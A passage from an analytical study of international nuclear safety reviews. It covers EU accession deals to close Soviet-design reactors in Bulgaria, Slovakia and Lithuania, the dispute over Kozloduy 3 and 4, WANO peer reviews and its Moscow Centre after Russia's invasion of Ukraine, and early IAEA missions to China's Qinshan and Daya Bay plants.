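Lithuania made a similar agreement in February 1994, promising in return for 33 million ECU not to run either Ignalina reactor after its pressure tubes needed replacing, which was expected between 1998 and 2004. It also agreed to a detailed safety study under an international panel. In February 1997 the panel reported that neither the plant's managers nor the regulator fully understood their responsibility for resolving the faults. It advised against restarting either reactor after that year's maintenance until certain key issues were settled. The plant announced a new improvement programme. Lithuania had relied on Ignalina for 88% of its electricity in 1993, and the government planned to keep the plant running for years.

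The EBRD was ready to lend Slovakia 412.5 million German marks towards two newer reactors at Mochovce if the country closed Bohunice V1, the pair of VVER-440/230s, by 2000 and raised electricity prices. Slovakia refused these terms, and in March 1995 its government withdrew the loan request and turned to Czech and Russian lenders and contractors.

### Membership in return for closure dates

In December 1998 EU leaders agreed to use the accession process as a "lever" for closing reactors of the oldest Soviet designs, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1999). The following autumn the Commission was about to recommend which countries should start membership talks in early 2000. Slovakia and Lithuania announced in September 1999 that they would close reactors, and Bulgaria did the same in late November. Bulgaria's prime minister had earlier called the demand for a timetable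 a "meaningless diktat".

Slovakia named 2006 and 2008 as its closure dates, but some of the other promises were vague. Lithuania committed to closing only Ignalina 1, before 2005. Bulgaria agreed to close Kozloduy 1 and 2 before 2003 but put off setting dates for Units 3 and 4 until 2002, saying only that they would close before 2008 and 2010. The Council of the European Union's *Peer Review Status Report on Nuclear Safety in the Context of Enlargement* (2002) recorded the EU's "understanding" that both units would close by 2006. The accession treaties then made closure a legal obligation.

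The table combines the deadlines from the 1990s with dates from the European Court of Auditors' *EU Financial Assistance for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Plants* (2011).

| Reactors | In service | Deadline sought in the 1990s | End of design life | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 and 2 | 1974, 1975 | End of 1997 | 2004, 2005 | 2002 |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4 | 1981, 1982 | End of 1998 | 2011 | 2006 |
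| Bohunice V1, Units 1 and 2 | 1980, 1981 | 2000 (Slovakia refused) | 2008, 2010 | 2006, 2008 |
| Ignalina 1 and 2 | 1984, 1987 | When pressure tubes needed replacing | 2013, 2017 | 2004, 2009 |

The eight reactors together lost about 36 years of design life, nearly half of it at Ignalina. Van Oudenaren warned in 2001 that the EU might have little leverage over countries that had already joined. Lithuania, a member from 2004, campaigned until 2009 to delay Ignalina 2's closure to 2012, according to a document on Parltrack, a website that tracks EU legislation. Lithuania still closed the reactor on schedule, and Slovakia also met its closure dates after joining.

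The EU paid far more for these closures than the donors had offered in the 1990s. The European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016) put the total from 1999 to 2020 at €3.8 billion. Lithuania received €1,818 million (about €909 million per reactor), Bulgaria €1,143 million (about €286 million per reactor) and Slovakia €849 million (about €425 million per reactor). The money went towards dismantling the plants and, until 2013, towards replacing or saving energy. It was not enough even for the dismantling, which the auditors expected to cost at least €5.7 billion.

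### The Western regulators' assessments

The EU also had technical advice from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), which brought together the heads of ten national regulators. WENRA issued a first report in March 1999 and a fuller one, *Nuclear safety in EU candidate countries*, in October 2000. Its experts compared each plant with current practice in Western Europe, using evidence from aid projects and meetings with operators and regulators. They did not assess each plant's safety in detail, and they avoided comparing the plants' calculated accident risks because the available studies varied in depth and quality.

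WENRA concluded that Ignalina, though much improved, could not realistically become as safe as Western reactors of the same age. Kozloduy 1 to 4 had not reached an acceptable level, and work there was at least three years behind the work at Bohunice. Bohunice V1 could reach the Western level if engineers resolved one remaining question, whether the sealed rooms around the reactor could cope with a break in the largest cooling pipes.

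The regulators judged two plants of the same model differently, but both had to close. All three governments had made their first closure commitments before the October 2000 report. The March 1999 version may have influenced them, although WENRA admitted that in some cases it lacked enough direct information to form an opinion. The European Court of Auditors traces the label "non-upgradable", which the EU applied to every VVER-440/230 and RBMK, to a 1993 Commission study. WENRA's work gave the EU a more recent technical case for a demand it was already making, though that case was fairly weak for Bohunice.

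### The dispute over Kozloduy 3 and 4

Bulgaria resisted closing Units 3 and 4 more than Units 1 and 2. Units 3 and 4 were newer and better designed, with three independent sets of safety equipment instead of two and an emergency cooling system meant to cope with large pipe breaks. Nuclear Engineering International's *Kozloduy*, which argues the plant's case, describes three upgrade programmes for the four old units that had cost $311 million in total by 2002. The last programme concentrated on Units 3 and 4. In 2001 and 2002, engineers fitted both with a condenser that lowers the pressure in the sealed rooms after a pipe breaks. According to the article, leakage from those rooms fell to less than a thirty-fifth of its earlier level.

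These changes addressed the weakness WENRA had singled out, and most of the condenser work was done after its report. In 1991 the IAEA had called it imprudent to run these reactors. In June 2002 an IAEA team visited at the government's request. The IAEA (2002) announced that operational and design safety now matched the improvements at other plants of similar age. The reactors could cope with a break in any pipe of the main cooling circuit, and many of the measures went further than planned.

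Bulgaria's chief negotiator, Meglena Kuneva, admitted that the result "didn't change anything" in the membership talks, Nuclear Engineering International reported. She said the IAEA had not assessed design safety, the Commission's main concern, but the agency's announcement contradicts her.

On 26 September 2002 the Bulgarian government accepted 2006 as the closing date for Kozloduy Units 3 and 4, provided that the EU's Atomic Questions Group, which advises the Council on nuclear safety, examined the reactors and the EU took the results into account. BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* (2025), which reprints the Bulgarian news agency's report from that day, shows that ministers hoped to revisit the closing date after the examination.

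Early in 2003 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled on an appeal by lawyers and Socialist members of parliament who opposed closure. It found that the government's decision on Units 3 and 4 contradicted parliament's decision of July 2002, according to *Kozloduy 1 and 2 shut court blocks closure 3 and 4*, an article by the anti-nuclear group WISE. Kuneva replied that the ruling did not directly affect the negotiating position. An energy ministry spokesman said the government had to honour the ruling but added, "We don't know how to comply with it", as Nuclear Engineering International's *Supreme court annuls Kozloduy closure decision* reported. In May the Bulgarian regulator licensed Unit 3 for eight more years and Unit 4 for ten.

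A 12-member team of EU experts visited in November 2003 and concluded that Bulgaria had adequately addressed all the group's recommendations and needed no further monitoring. The team's leader, Antonio Madonna, confirmed that Bulgaria had met the EU's safety recommendations, according to Bellona (2003), an environmental group. Supporters saw this as proof that the reactors could stay open. But the recommendations dated from 2001, and the group took the expected closures into account when it first checked Bulgaria's response in 2002. Bulgaria could therefore satisfy every recommendation without the EU having judged the reactors fit to run until 2013.

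Bulgarian officials and their allies argued that the closure was political. Two British members of the European Parliament objected that the 1999 agreement rested on ten-year-old criteria (Chichester and Van Orden, 2003, *Review of the closure dates for the Kozloduy nuclear power plant units*). In a 2005 poll, 75% of respondents wanted to keep the two reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Bulgaria*. BTA reports an estimate that closing all four units early cost Bulgaria more than €8 billion. That figure depends heavily on how long the units would otherwise have run, since they had only about 15 years of design life left combined.

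The European Commission's *"Kozloduy Programme" Ex Ante Evaluation* (2009) argued that a single event could still disable several safety systems and that the sealed rooms gave limited protection. It said that adding a containment comparable to those of modern Western reactors did not appear economically feasible.

Both sides could be right about the facts because they used different standards. The IAEA compared Units 3 and 4 with other improved reactors of their age, and its finding on pipe breaks did not mean they had a Western containment. Bulgaria had the better argument about procedure, because the EU based its demand for closure on safety but never said what technical result would change the date. The Commission also acknowledged in 2009 that Bulgaria could still ask to restart the two units in exceptional economic circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with its description of them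 as a major safety risk.

On 30 November 2006 the European Parliament voted 269 to 264 against a call for flexibility on the closing date, according to WISE's *European Parliament Dismisses Call for "Flexibility"* (2006). Bulgaria shut both reactors on 31 December and joined the EU the next day.

### The same models in Russia and Armenia

Russia and Armenia kept their VVER-440/230s running. The table's Kola licence dates come from World Nuclear News' *Russia's Kola plant completes second WANO review*. Its other dates come from the World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession*, and some of them are years old.

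| Reactors | First power | Upgrades | Extension or closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kola 1 and 2 | 1973, 1974 | Substantial | Licences extended to 2033 and 2029 |
| Novovoronezh 3 and 4 | 1971, 1972 | Substantial | Lives extended; closure once expected in 2016 and 2017, but Unit 4 hosted an OSART team in 2025 |
| Armenia 2 | 1980 | Built to resist earthquakes; later upgraded | Shut in 1989, restarted in 1995; closure once expected in 2016 |
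| Kozloduy 3 and 4 | 1980, 1982 | Extensive, including a new pressure-reducing condenser | Closed in 2006 despite licences to 2011 and 2013 |
| Bohunice V1 | 1978, 1980 | Major refurbishment, including new emergency cooling | Closed in 2006 and 2008 |

Kola 1 will be 60 years old if it runs until its licence expires. Kozloduy 4, which had a more advanced design, closed at 24. Among the RBMKs, Ignalina 1 closed after 21 years, while Leningrad 1, which was older, closed after 45.

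Russia also accepted Western funding from the EBRD in 1993, but it soon broke the safety-related commitments attached to the money. Van Oudenaren explains that the aid was too small compared with Russia's needs to give donors much influence, and that the two sides disagreed about the future of nuclear power in Russia.

Armenia shut both its reactors after the December 1988 earthquake, but it depended heavily on nuclear electricity and decided in 1993 to restart the newer one. The EU wanted the plant closed but could not offer membership in return. Van Oudenaren considers this the worst of the Western approaches because donors insisted on early closure without providing enough incentives or penalties to achieve it, and gave little immediate help to make the reactor safer.

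### What closed the reactors

The Russian reactors show that critical reviews were not enough to close a VVER-440/230. Kola and Novovoronezh had the same serious design faults as Kozloduy and Bohunice. The difference was that Bulgaria and Slovakia, which closed their reactors of this type, wanted to join the EU.

The timing supports this explanation. Reviewers had reported the main faults by 1992, and donors had been asking for closures since 1993, but Bulgaria, Slovakia and Lithuania agreed to them only in 1999, all within about three months and just before the EU chose the next countries for membership negotiations. By then the reactors were in better condition than when the reviews began.

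Still, the comparison covers very few decisions. The eight closures followed from agreements by three governments, and one government decided what happened to all the Russian reactors. Russia also differed from the applicants because it had designed the reactors and had its own industry to maintain them, so it needed less foreign help. In Slovakia, voters replaced the government in 1998, and the new ministers expected less demand for electricity. Either change might have brought Bohunice's closure forward without the EU.

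Reactors also closed under pressure other than an offer of EU membership. The Greifswald reactors had already closed under West German safety rules. Ukraine, which was not a candidate for membership, agreed in 1995 to close the remaining Chernobyl reactors by 2000 in return for aid, and did so. It also hoped to improve its standing with the West and its long-term chances of joining the EU.

The reviews contributed to the outcome by giving the EU technical grounds for demanding closure. They also led to years of repairs at reactors that stayed open much longer than donors had wanted. Kozloduy 3 and 4 ran for eight years past the 1998 deadline, so the work reviewers recommended probably did more for safety in those years than the unkept promise to close.

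### What hosts could learn from Kozloduy

After the 2006 parliamentary vote, the Greens argued that large investments in upgrades were "no ticket to life time extension", according to Greens/EFA's *Nuclear power in Bulgaria*. An operator could conclude that a good safety review would not help keep a reactor open. The article setting out Kozloduy's case warned that closing reactors for non-technical reasons would weaken operators' interest in safety, end improvement programmes and demoralise staff.

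Some evidence supports that warning. Kozloduy's managers delayed some improvements to Units 1 and 2 once they knew the units would close early. At Ignalina 2, a second, independent shutdown system was behind schedule in 2002, which seriously concerned the Council's experts. They also asked Lithuania and Slovakia to keep staff motivated at the plants due to close.

But favourable assessments did help reactors that the EU had not already labelled non-upgradable. WENRA expected Kozloduy 5 and 6, both VVER-1000s, to reach the Western level if Bulgaria modernised them properly. They stayed open, with a European loan of €212.5 million for the work. Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the EU without having to close their VVER-440/213s, which WENRA had judged comparable to Western reactors or likely to become so. The more accurate lesson for a host is to agree in advance what a good result will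 change. Bulgaria tried this in September 2002, three years after it had agreed to early closure.

Russia has continued to invite reviewers to plants with its oldest VVERs, so the Kozloduy case evidently did not deter it. But Russia also risked less, because no foreign government could make it close a reactor after a bad report.

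## Evidence from reviews kept confidential: WANO, its Moscow Centre and Russian plants

Russian plants also host reviews by other nuclear operators, and the reports stay within the industry. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises these reviews, began in Moscow in May 1989. Representatives of 150 organisations running nuclear plants in 31 countries came to sign its charter, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989). They wanted to exchange information on reactors faster, build a shared database and put the staff of different plants in direct contact. They also hoped to improve the industry's public image.

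WANO's members at first agreed only to share operating experience and information about events, according to *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development* (Mitchell, 2019), a speech that WANO's chairman gave in Russia. WANO carried out its first peer review in 1992 and its 200th in 2003.

### How a plant comes to belong to a regional centre

WANO divides its members among regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Each centre has its own governing board and organises reviews of its members' plants. WANO has a main office in London and opened another in Shanghai in 2021. Its central board approves each company's application to join and the company's affiliation.

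An operator's WANO centre depends mainly on location, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022), but evidently also on reactor type. WANO's *Year-End Highlights Report 2021* (2024) lists the members of each centre in July 2022. Of Finland's two operators, Fortum, which runs the Soviet-designed reactors at Loviisa, belonged to the Moscow Centre, and TVO belonged to the Paris Centre. Chinese companies belonged to all four centres, and the operator of the Russian-built reactors at Tianwan belonged to the Moscow Centre. A company can also have a second affiliation. India's operator was a member of the Tokyo Centre and was also affiliated with the Moscow Centre.

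Grouping plants by design gives them reviewers who know the technology. An engineer from Loviisa, for example, knows how a VVER-440 behaves and which parts tend to fail. But it also means that reviewers of a Russian plant tend to come from operators who learned on the same designs, and many of those operators depend on Russia for fuel or spare parts.

### A peer review, step by step

WANO's reviewers assess a plant against the association's own "Performance Objectives and Criteria". An official from the regional centre often leads the team. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 12 experts spent two weeks at Novovoronezh watching staff at all the operating units. They examined 12 areas, including repairs, engineering support, radiation protection and training. Together they had taken part in 335 earlier reviews, an average of 28 each.

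The team discusses its results with managers at a final meeting and then writes a detailed report. WANO calls each fault an "area for improvement". The plant decides how to correct the faults and can receive support missions. In these, specialists train staff, check one part of the plant's work or explain how other plants handle a problem. Aksenov's (2019) slides on the Moscow Centre's work, *Деятельность Московского Центра ВАО АЭС по повышению безопасности и надежности АЭС*, show that reviewers later return to check progress.

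At Kola, this repeat review took five days. According to World Nuclear News, the team checked what the plant had done about faults reviewers found in 2017 in areas such as operations, repairs and emergency preparedness. WANO's last two reviews of the floating plant in Pevek were four years apart, in 2022 and 2026.

WANO also reviews the companies that own the plants, usually every six years. Armenian NPP's *The WANO Moscow Center Conducts a Corporate Peer Review* (2019) describes a ten-day visit to Armenia's operator by six experts from Russia, Ukraine, Hungary, Iran and Japan. They examined seven areas, including leadership, human resources and independent oversight. Such a review can reach the executives who set a plant's budget, which a review of the plant alone might not.

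WANO has no equivalent of the IAEA's 90-day rule for releasing reports. At Kola the report went to the plant's managers, and at Novovoronezh it went to Rosenergoatom, Russia's operator. The public is told only what the host chooses to announce. Other members learn about common faults from WANO reports that combine review findings with accounts of past events.

Those announcements can mislead. At the end of the Novovoronezh review, the Moscow Centre's first deputy director gave the plant a certificate confirming that the review had been successful and "without violations". This more probably means that the review followed WANO's rules than that the plant passed.

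### How members press a weak plant

WANO cannot fine an operator or close a reactor, so it relies on managers' dislike of doing worse than their colleagues. It grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and calculates an index out of 100 from its operating figures. *Роль ВАО АЭС по обеспечению безопасности атомной энергетики в современных условиях* (Aksenov, 2022) lists the targets for 2030. Nearly all plants should earn a 1 or 2, with an occasional 3. None should earn a 4 or 5, which suggests that some did when WANO set the target. Every plant should also score above 80 on the index.

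The grades of individual plants are not public, but Aksenov's 2019 slides include a chart of index scores for 67 reactors in the Moscow Centre. Kola 1 and Novovoronezh 4, both early VVER-440s, had two of the four lowest scores. All ten RBMKs on the chart were in the lower half. A low score does not necessarily mean a reactor is dangerous, because a long shutdown for repairs can lower the score, and Novovoronezh 4 shut down for modernisation around this time. Still, the ranking shows that the centre did not hide its Russian members' weak results from their colleagues.

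The next table combines the centres' index scores from those slides with reactor numbers from Aksenov's *Об истории и перспективах развития атомной энергетики* (2023).

| Centre | Index, early 2019 | Operating reactors, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 95.7 | 105 |
| Moscow | 85.4 | 52 |
| Tokyo | 85.0 | 97 |
| Paris | 81.7 | 156 |

By this index, the Moscow Centre's plants ran slightly better than those in the Paris Centre, which includes most of Western Europe. The index does not cover containment strength, so it does not address the main Western objection to the older Soviet designs.

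WANO's leaders also raise problems directly with the heads of member companies. In 2021 WANO's chairman and chief executive held regional meetings with them to discuss weaknesses in leadership and how far plants had acted on WANO's earlier safety advice. A chief executive who has to explain poor results to other chief executives may find money for repairs that a plant manager could not get.

The 2011 Fukushima accident led WANO to ask more of its members. A commission of 14 chief executives and other senior managers from 12 countries, led by Mitchell, recommended changes that became 12 projects. WANO made reviews more frequent, introduced company reviews and gave more attention to severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and the basics of safe design. WANO also reviews every new reactor before its first startup. One project concerned "transparency and visibility", but WANO still keeps its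 review reports private.

Mitchell quoted WANO's chief executive as saying that members had made about 6,000 safety improvements after Fukushima. Like the IAEA's 97% figure, this total counts minor and major changes equally.

In 2021, when the pandemic made it hard for foreigners to travel, WANO sent some of its staff to review new reactors in their home countries. In some cases a plant's own simulator instructors assessed the control room crews, using scenarios WANO had agreed to, and passed on the results. WANO considered these reviews effective, but crews assessed by their own instructors received little outside scrutiny.

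### Whether the Moscow Centre provides foreign scrutiny

The Moscow Centre's member list for July 2022 has 20 names. Five are Russian: Rosenergoatom, the nuclear icebreaker fleet, two service companies and a research institute. The others include operators in Armenia, Belarus, Bulgaria, China, Iran and several EU countries.

Vasily Aksenov, director of the Moscow Centre since 2015, spent years at Rosenergoatom's Kalinin plant, where he was chief engineer, and later worked for a Rosatom repair company, according to WANO. When his staff review a Russian plant, they are reviewing his former employer. The centre's board provides some balance, since its chairman in October 2025 was the head of Armenia's operator, according to Armenian NPP's *Participation in the Meetings of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO)* (2025).

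An adviser to the Moscow Centre led the repeat review at Kola, with a team of specialists only from Russia and Ukraine. He praised the plant's preparation and said it was "on the right track". The Ukrainians, though foreign, also came from an industry that had grown up in the Soviet Union. Other Kola teams were more varied. Mitchell, who had been chief nuclear officer at Ontario Power Generation in Canada, recalled visiting the plant for a peer review.

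Rosatom described all 13 experts in the 2026 review at Pevek as international but did not give their nationalities. Atom Media's *The World's Only Floating Nuclear Power Plant Completes Scheduled WANO Moscow Center Peer Review* mentions one foreigner, a Chinese representative who took part in a separate review at the plant's St Petersburg branch.

The Kola repeat review is weak evidence that Russia accepts scrutiny from its rivals, because no reviewer came from a rival's industry. Reviewers from the same country can still be strict. American operators have long relied on one another's criticism, and an engineer from Balakovo may notice a badly maintained valve at Kola sooner than a visitor from Canada would.

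### Who left after the invasion of Ukraine

Before the invasion, Ukraine's operator, Energoatom, had arranged to leave the Moscow Centre's review programme. In October 2019 its president and the chairmen of WANO's Moscow and Paris centres signed an agreement for Paris to carry out Energoatom's reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. The two centres had reviewed the Rovno plant in February 2017, in WANO's first review by more than one centre.

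Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 31 March, WANO's board moved Energoatom and its 15 reactors to the Paris Centre, according to *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). Six of those reactors were at the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces had occupied earlier that month. The closed Chernobyl plant also moved there in July. Chornobyl NPP explained that Russian troops had seized the site and that the Moscow Centre had not condemned Russia's actions.

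Operators in the EU moved later. In July 2022 the Moscow Centre still included ČEZ of the Czech Republic, Fortum of Finland, Paks of Hungary, Slovenské elektrárne of Slovakia and Kozloduy of Bulgaria. WANO now lists all but Kozloduy under its Paris Centre. It does not give dates or reasons for the moves, but the war is the most likely cause, since all four had stayed with Moscow for decades.

The number of operating reactors in the Moscow Centre fell from 76 in 2019 to 52 in September 2023, and Ukraine's 15 accounted for most of the drop. Attendance at a technical meeting at Novovoronezh in April 2026 gives some idea of who still takes part. Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026) reports that participants came from Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus. All six countries operate or are building reactors of Soviet or Russian design.

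The war also made it harder to assemble a team. In December 2022 Aksenov listed limits on travel by Russian, Belarusian and Iranian specialists, on exchanging information and on bringing in experts from other centres. His staff responded by holding some events remotely, sending people through third countries and choosing experts who faced no travel ban. Payments were also difficult, because the centre had to find a suitable bank for each one.

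These changes probably made the centre's reviews of Russian plants less independent. Four of the operators that left worked under regulators in EU countries, while most of those that remained rely on Rosatom for reactors, fuel or services and may not want to offend it. But they also have a strong reason to find faults, because a weakness at Novovoronezh could also exist in their own reactors. The published accounts do not show which motive is stronger.

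### Zaporizhzhia

WANO formally moved Zaporizhzhia to its Paris Centre, but Russia controlled the plant. In October 2022 President Vladimir Putin ordered its transfer to Russian management, which Ukraine rejected as illegal. Russia set up a subsidiary to run it, first under a former director of the Balakovo plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators back Ukraine for Zaporizhzhia ownership*.

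WANO's board responded that month with a resolution calling for operators to be free to do their work safely. The chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said that WANO would normally schedule a peer review immediately but could not do so until its staff would be safe, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*. Peer review is limited in this way because it relies on staff from other plants, who cannot be expected to work under shellfire.

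In September 2024 WANO extended its promise of support to Russia's Kursk plant, which by then was also close to the fighting. WANO (2024) called military activity near the plants an "unacceptable risk" but did not name the country responsible. It promised that no member plant would become isolated from the industry. TASS reported that Rosenergoatom's chief executive attended WANO's general meeting in Abu Dhabi that year.

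WANO kept both Russian and Ukrainian operators as members. Chernobyl's managers disliked the Moscow Centre's silence but chose to change centres rather than leave WANO. If WANO had expelled Rosenergoatom, engineers at Russian plants could have lost access to warnings about faults elsewhere, and foreign operators could have lost warnings from Russia.

The IAEA has kept experts at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022 to monitor safety during the occupation, which is a different task from an OSART mission. A representative of the plant's Russian operator told TASS in 2024 that the experts described the situation accurately and that their presence would continue. However, the Russian side restricted their access. According to Bellona, as of December 2023 the experts had been unable to inspect the north-western part of any of the six turbine halls since mid-October. A planned inspection of three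 reactor roofs did not take place either.

Staffing is another concern. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators* reports that, in February 2026, an Energoatom representative said only 22 licensed specialists remained, down from 159 before the occupation. Energoatom is a party to the dispute and no longer runs the plant, so its figure needs checking. A normal peer review would cover training and staffing.

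### Russia's IAEA missions since 1992

More has been published about the IAEA's missions to Russia than about WANO's reviews. Russia hosted no IAEA missions between 1993 and 2005, even though it received Western safety aid for part of that time, so the need for money alone does not explain when it invited reviewers.

The 2017 mission to Leningrad covered one RBMK, Unit 4. The 2018 review was of the head office of Rosenergoatom, which sets policy for every Russian plant. A head-office review can help plants that Russia has not offered for an OSART mission, but the reviewers cannot see whether shift crews at those plants follow the policy.

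The Leningrad team included several Western experts, but none of the seven outside experts who reviewed Novovoronezh 4 and 6 in January 2025 came from a Western country. Some came from Belarus, China and Iran, which all have Russian-built reactors and operators that belong to WANO's Moscow Centre. The two kinds of review therefore now draw partly on the same countries. Western companies may have been unwilling to send staff to Russia during the war, or Russia may have preferred reviewers from friendlier states.

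The plant's press release on the results, Atom Media's *IAEA experts reviewed the operational safety of Units 4 and 6* (2025), differs from the IAEA's account in World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds commitment to safety at Novovoronezh plant*.

| Subject | IAEA's account | Plant's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result | Staff are knowledgeable and committed to improving safety | All areas reviewed were "compliant with IAEA standards" |
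| Good practice | A control room display showing the risk of hydrogen igniting in the containment during a severe accident | A practice in accident management |
| Improvements needed | More consistent use of methods to prevent human error, better maintenance, better monitoring and reporting of equipment condition | Four recommendations, with no details |

The IAEA did not declare the plant compliant. Its teams look for faults in the areas they review and do not certify that everything else meets the standards. The press release is also inconsistent, because a "recommendation" in an OSART report means the plant fell short of an IAEA standard. That may be the wrong word, since the plant's director spoke of "suggestions", the milder grade, in a statement carried by Nuclear Engineering International.

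The press release leaves out the more important details, which are that Unit 4 has been in service since 1972 and that the IAEA wanted the plant to improve both its maintenance and its reporting of worn or faulty equipment. Russia accepted the criticism in that it let the IAEA announce it, but the plant did not repeat it to its own public.

### Learning from reviews that outsiders cannot read

Two reviews of the Novovoronezh plant show how much less the public learns when findings are kept confidential. WANO and the IAEA each sent about a dozen people there for two weeks or more, and both teams watched staff at work. Anyone could read about three weaknesses after the IAEA's visit, but outsiders learned from WANO's visit only that the plant had been open and had received a certificate. WANO's team may have found more faults than the IAEA's, and more serious ones, but nobody outside the industry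 can tell.

WANO does better than the IAEA on the second of the five tests, whether the host gives up choosing which plant is reviewed. An operator can keep a weak plant out of OSART missions indefinitely, whereas WANO reviews its members' plants regularly. Russia's Kursk plant is missing from Rosatom's list of OSART hosts, but it appears with the others on the Moscow Centre's 2019 ranking.

Members' behaviour is some evidence that the reviews are useful. Energoatom could read its own reports and knew how thorough they were. When it lost confidence in the Moscow Centre, it asked for reviews from Paris and stayed in the association alongside Rosenergoatom. However, it might have stayed even if it had thought little of the reviews, because membership also brings technical help and standing in the industry.

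Confidentiality probably makes staff more willing to talk, but WANO could publish some totals without exposing anyone. For each centre, it could give the number of plants given either of the two lowest grades and the share of faults that plants had corrected by the repeat review. Outsiders could then see whether the Moscow Centre's reviewers became more lenient after the Czech, Finnish, Hungarian and Slovak operators left.

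## Evidence from a new nuclear state: reviews at China's first plants and since

China hosted its first IAEA review in 1989, when its first two nuclear power plants were still under construction. Qinshan, in Zhejiang province, had one reactor of Chinese design. Daya Bay, about 50 km from the centre of Hong Kong, had two French reactors and was part-owned by a Hong Kong electricity company.

China's nuclear industry mainly served the military until the late 1970s, according to the government's *National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998). The government created a nuclear safety regulator only in 1984. Engineers designed Qinshan before China had nuclear safety rules, so they consulted foreign standards, and the regulator later checked the plant against its own rules. Foreign reviewers could therefore offer experience that neither the operator nor the regulator yet had.

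### Which plants the first teams visited

The IAEA's table of missions lists six to China between 1989 and 1997 but does not name the plants. Other documents identify most of them.

| Year | Plant | Stage | Basis for the identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Qinshan, almost certainly | Under construction | China had already invited a team there by 1987 |
| 1990 and 1991 | Qinshan or Daya Bay | Under construction | China was building no other plants |
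| 1993 | Daya Bay | Shortly before fuel loading | A newspaper announced the visit |
| 1996 | Daya Bay | In operation | The IAEA published a summary |
| 1997 | Probably Qinshan | In operation | Elimination |

The evidence for 1989 comes from Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, who stopped in Hong Kong on 10 September 1987 after a trip to China. He had visited Qinshan but not Daya Bay, according to a Hong Kong government note, *Visit by Dr. Hans Blix, Director General, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (1987). Blix told legislators that China had recently invited a team of about 12 experts to visit Qinshan roughly a year before start-up. It had not yet invited a team to Daya Bay.

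The IAEA reported three pre-operational missions in 1989, to China, Poland and the Soviet Union. Its annual report gives no findings for China.

Fifteen IAEA experts were due at Daya Bay on 3 May 1993 for two weeks, according to the South China Morning Post's *Daya Bay prepares for fuel rods*. The plant had scheduled a large emergency exercise for the same period, and the team would have learned more from watching it than from a briefing. The newspaper's sources said the plant needed approval before it could load fuel. That approval had to come from the Chinese regulator, not the IAEA.

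The evidence that the 1997 mission went to Qinshan is indirect. The Chinese government reported that the IAEA had reviewed both Qinshan and Daya Bay before and after they began operating. The table lists only three missions after Qinshan started up in December 1991. Those of 1993 and 1996 went to Daya Bay, which leaves only the 1997 mission for Qinshan. The government's evaluation of the plants' safety mentioned the reviews in one sentence and gave no results.

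### Daya Bay, October 1996

Much more is known about the Daya Bay mission of 7 to 25 October 1996, which the IAEA's *OSART Programme Highlights 1995-1996* (1998) summarises. Both reactors had operated commercially for more than two years. The outside experts came from the Czech Republic, Germany, Hungary, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. None came from France, which had supplied the reactors and most of the plant's management procedures.

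The team praised the ambition of Daya Bay's managers, who wanted to match average plants of similar design within two years and be among the world's leading plants within five. But it thought the French procedures rested on assumptions that might not hold in China. Électricité de France, the French operator, had a large head office that guided its power stations, and Daya Bay had nothing comparable. Departments at Daya Bay were also more compartmentalised than in France.

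Much of the advice was about supervision. Managers needed to decide what standards they expected, tell staff and contractors, and spend more time in the plant checking that they were being met. Staff needed to report more defects. The plant had trained its reactor operators well but not its other workers, and its analyses of past events varied in quality. The team also suggested that the company have access to independent safety advice before making significant changes to policy or equipment.

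The experts saw staff breaking rules on chemical storage, fire protection, shift handovers, record keeping and radiation checks for people leaving controlled areas. These lapses, like the detailed findings at the Soviet plants in 1991, suggest that the host showed the experts real work.

A month later another OSART team visited Dampierre in France, which has four reactors of the same 900-megawatt class that had been running since the early 1980s. There too, staff did not always follow plant policy on using and changing procedures. Control room operators did not always monitor critical readings, and the plant did not always keep contamination inside controlled areas. Reviewers thus found lapses at an experienced Western plant similar to those at the Chinese one. Neither summary lists every finding, though, so nobody can use the two to decide which plant was better run.

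The Daya Bay mission covered seven of the eight areas that OSART missions normally covered at the time. It left out chemistry, which includes controlling the water that can corrode pipes and fuel, and the IAEA did not explain why. The team reviewed emergency planning, the subject that most concerned Hong Kong, but the published conclusions do not mention it.

Daya Bay's managers intended to invite reviewers to return in 1998. Lecture slides on the programme, titled *OSART*, list visits to both Daya Bay and Qinshan as planned for that year. The IAEA's table gives neither the dates nor the results of China's follow-up visits, so it does not show whether Daya Bay's staff began to follow the fire protection rules.

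### Hong Kong's objections

Hong Kong, then a British colony, was to take 70% of Daya Bay's electricity. The joint venture agreement of January 1985 had caused little alarm there, but after Chernobyl many residents turned against the plant. In 1986 China's minister of nuclear industry rejected a petition with a million signatures, according to the South China Morning Post's *Daya Bay born into controversy*.

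That September, Chinese officials in Beijing assured a visiting delegation of Hong Kong legislators that an IAEA team would review Daya Bay before it started up. They added that a Chinese expert had already served on an IAEA team in Finland. Two days after the delegation left, China signed the contracts with the plant's British and French suppliers.

The timing is good evidence that officials offered the Daya Bay review partly to calm Hong Kong. They rejected the million-signature petition but promised an inspection, which would not delay the project. However, this motive does not explain why China invited reviewers to Qinshan first, since that plant was more than 1,000 km from Hong Kong and had faced no similar petition.

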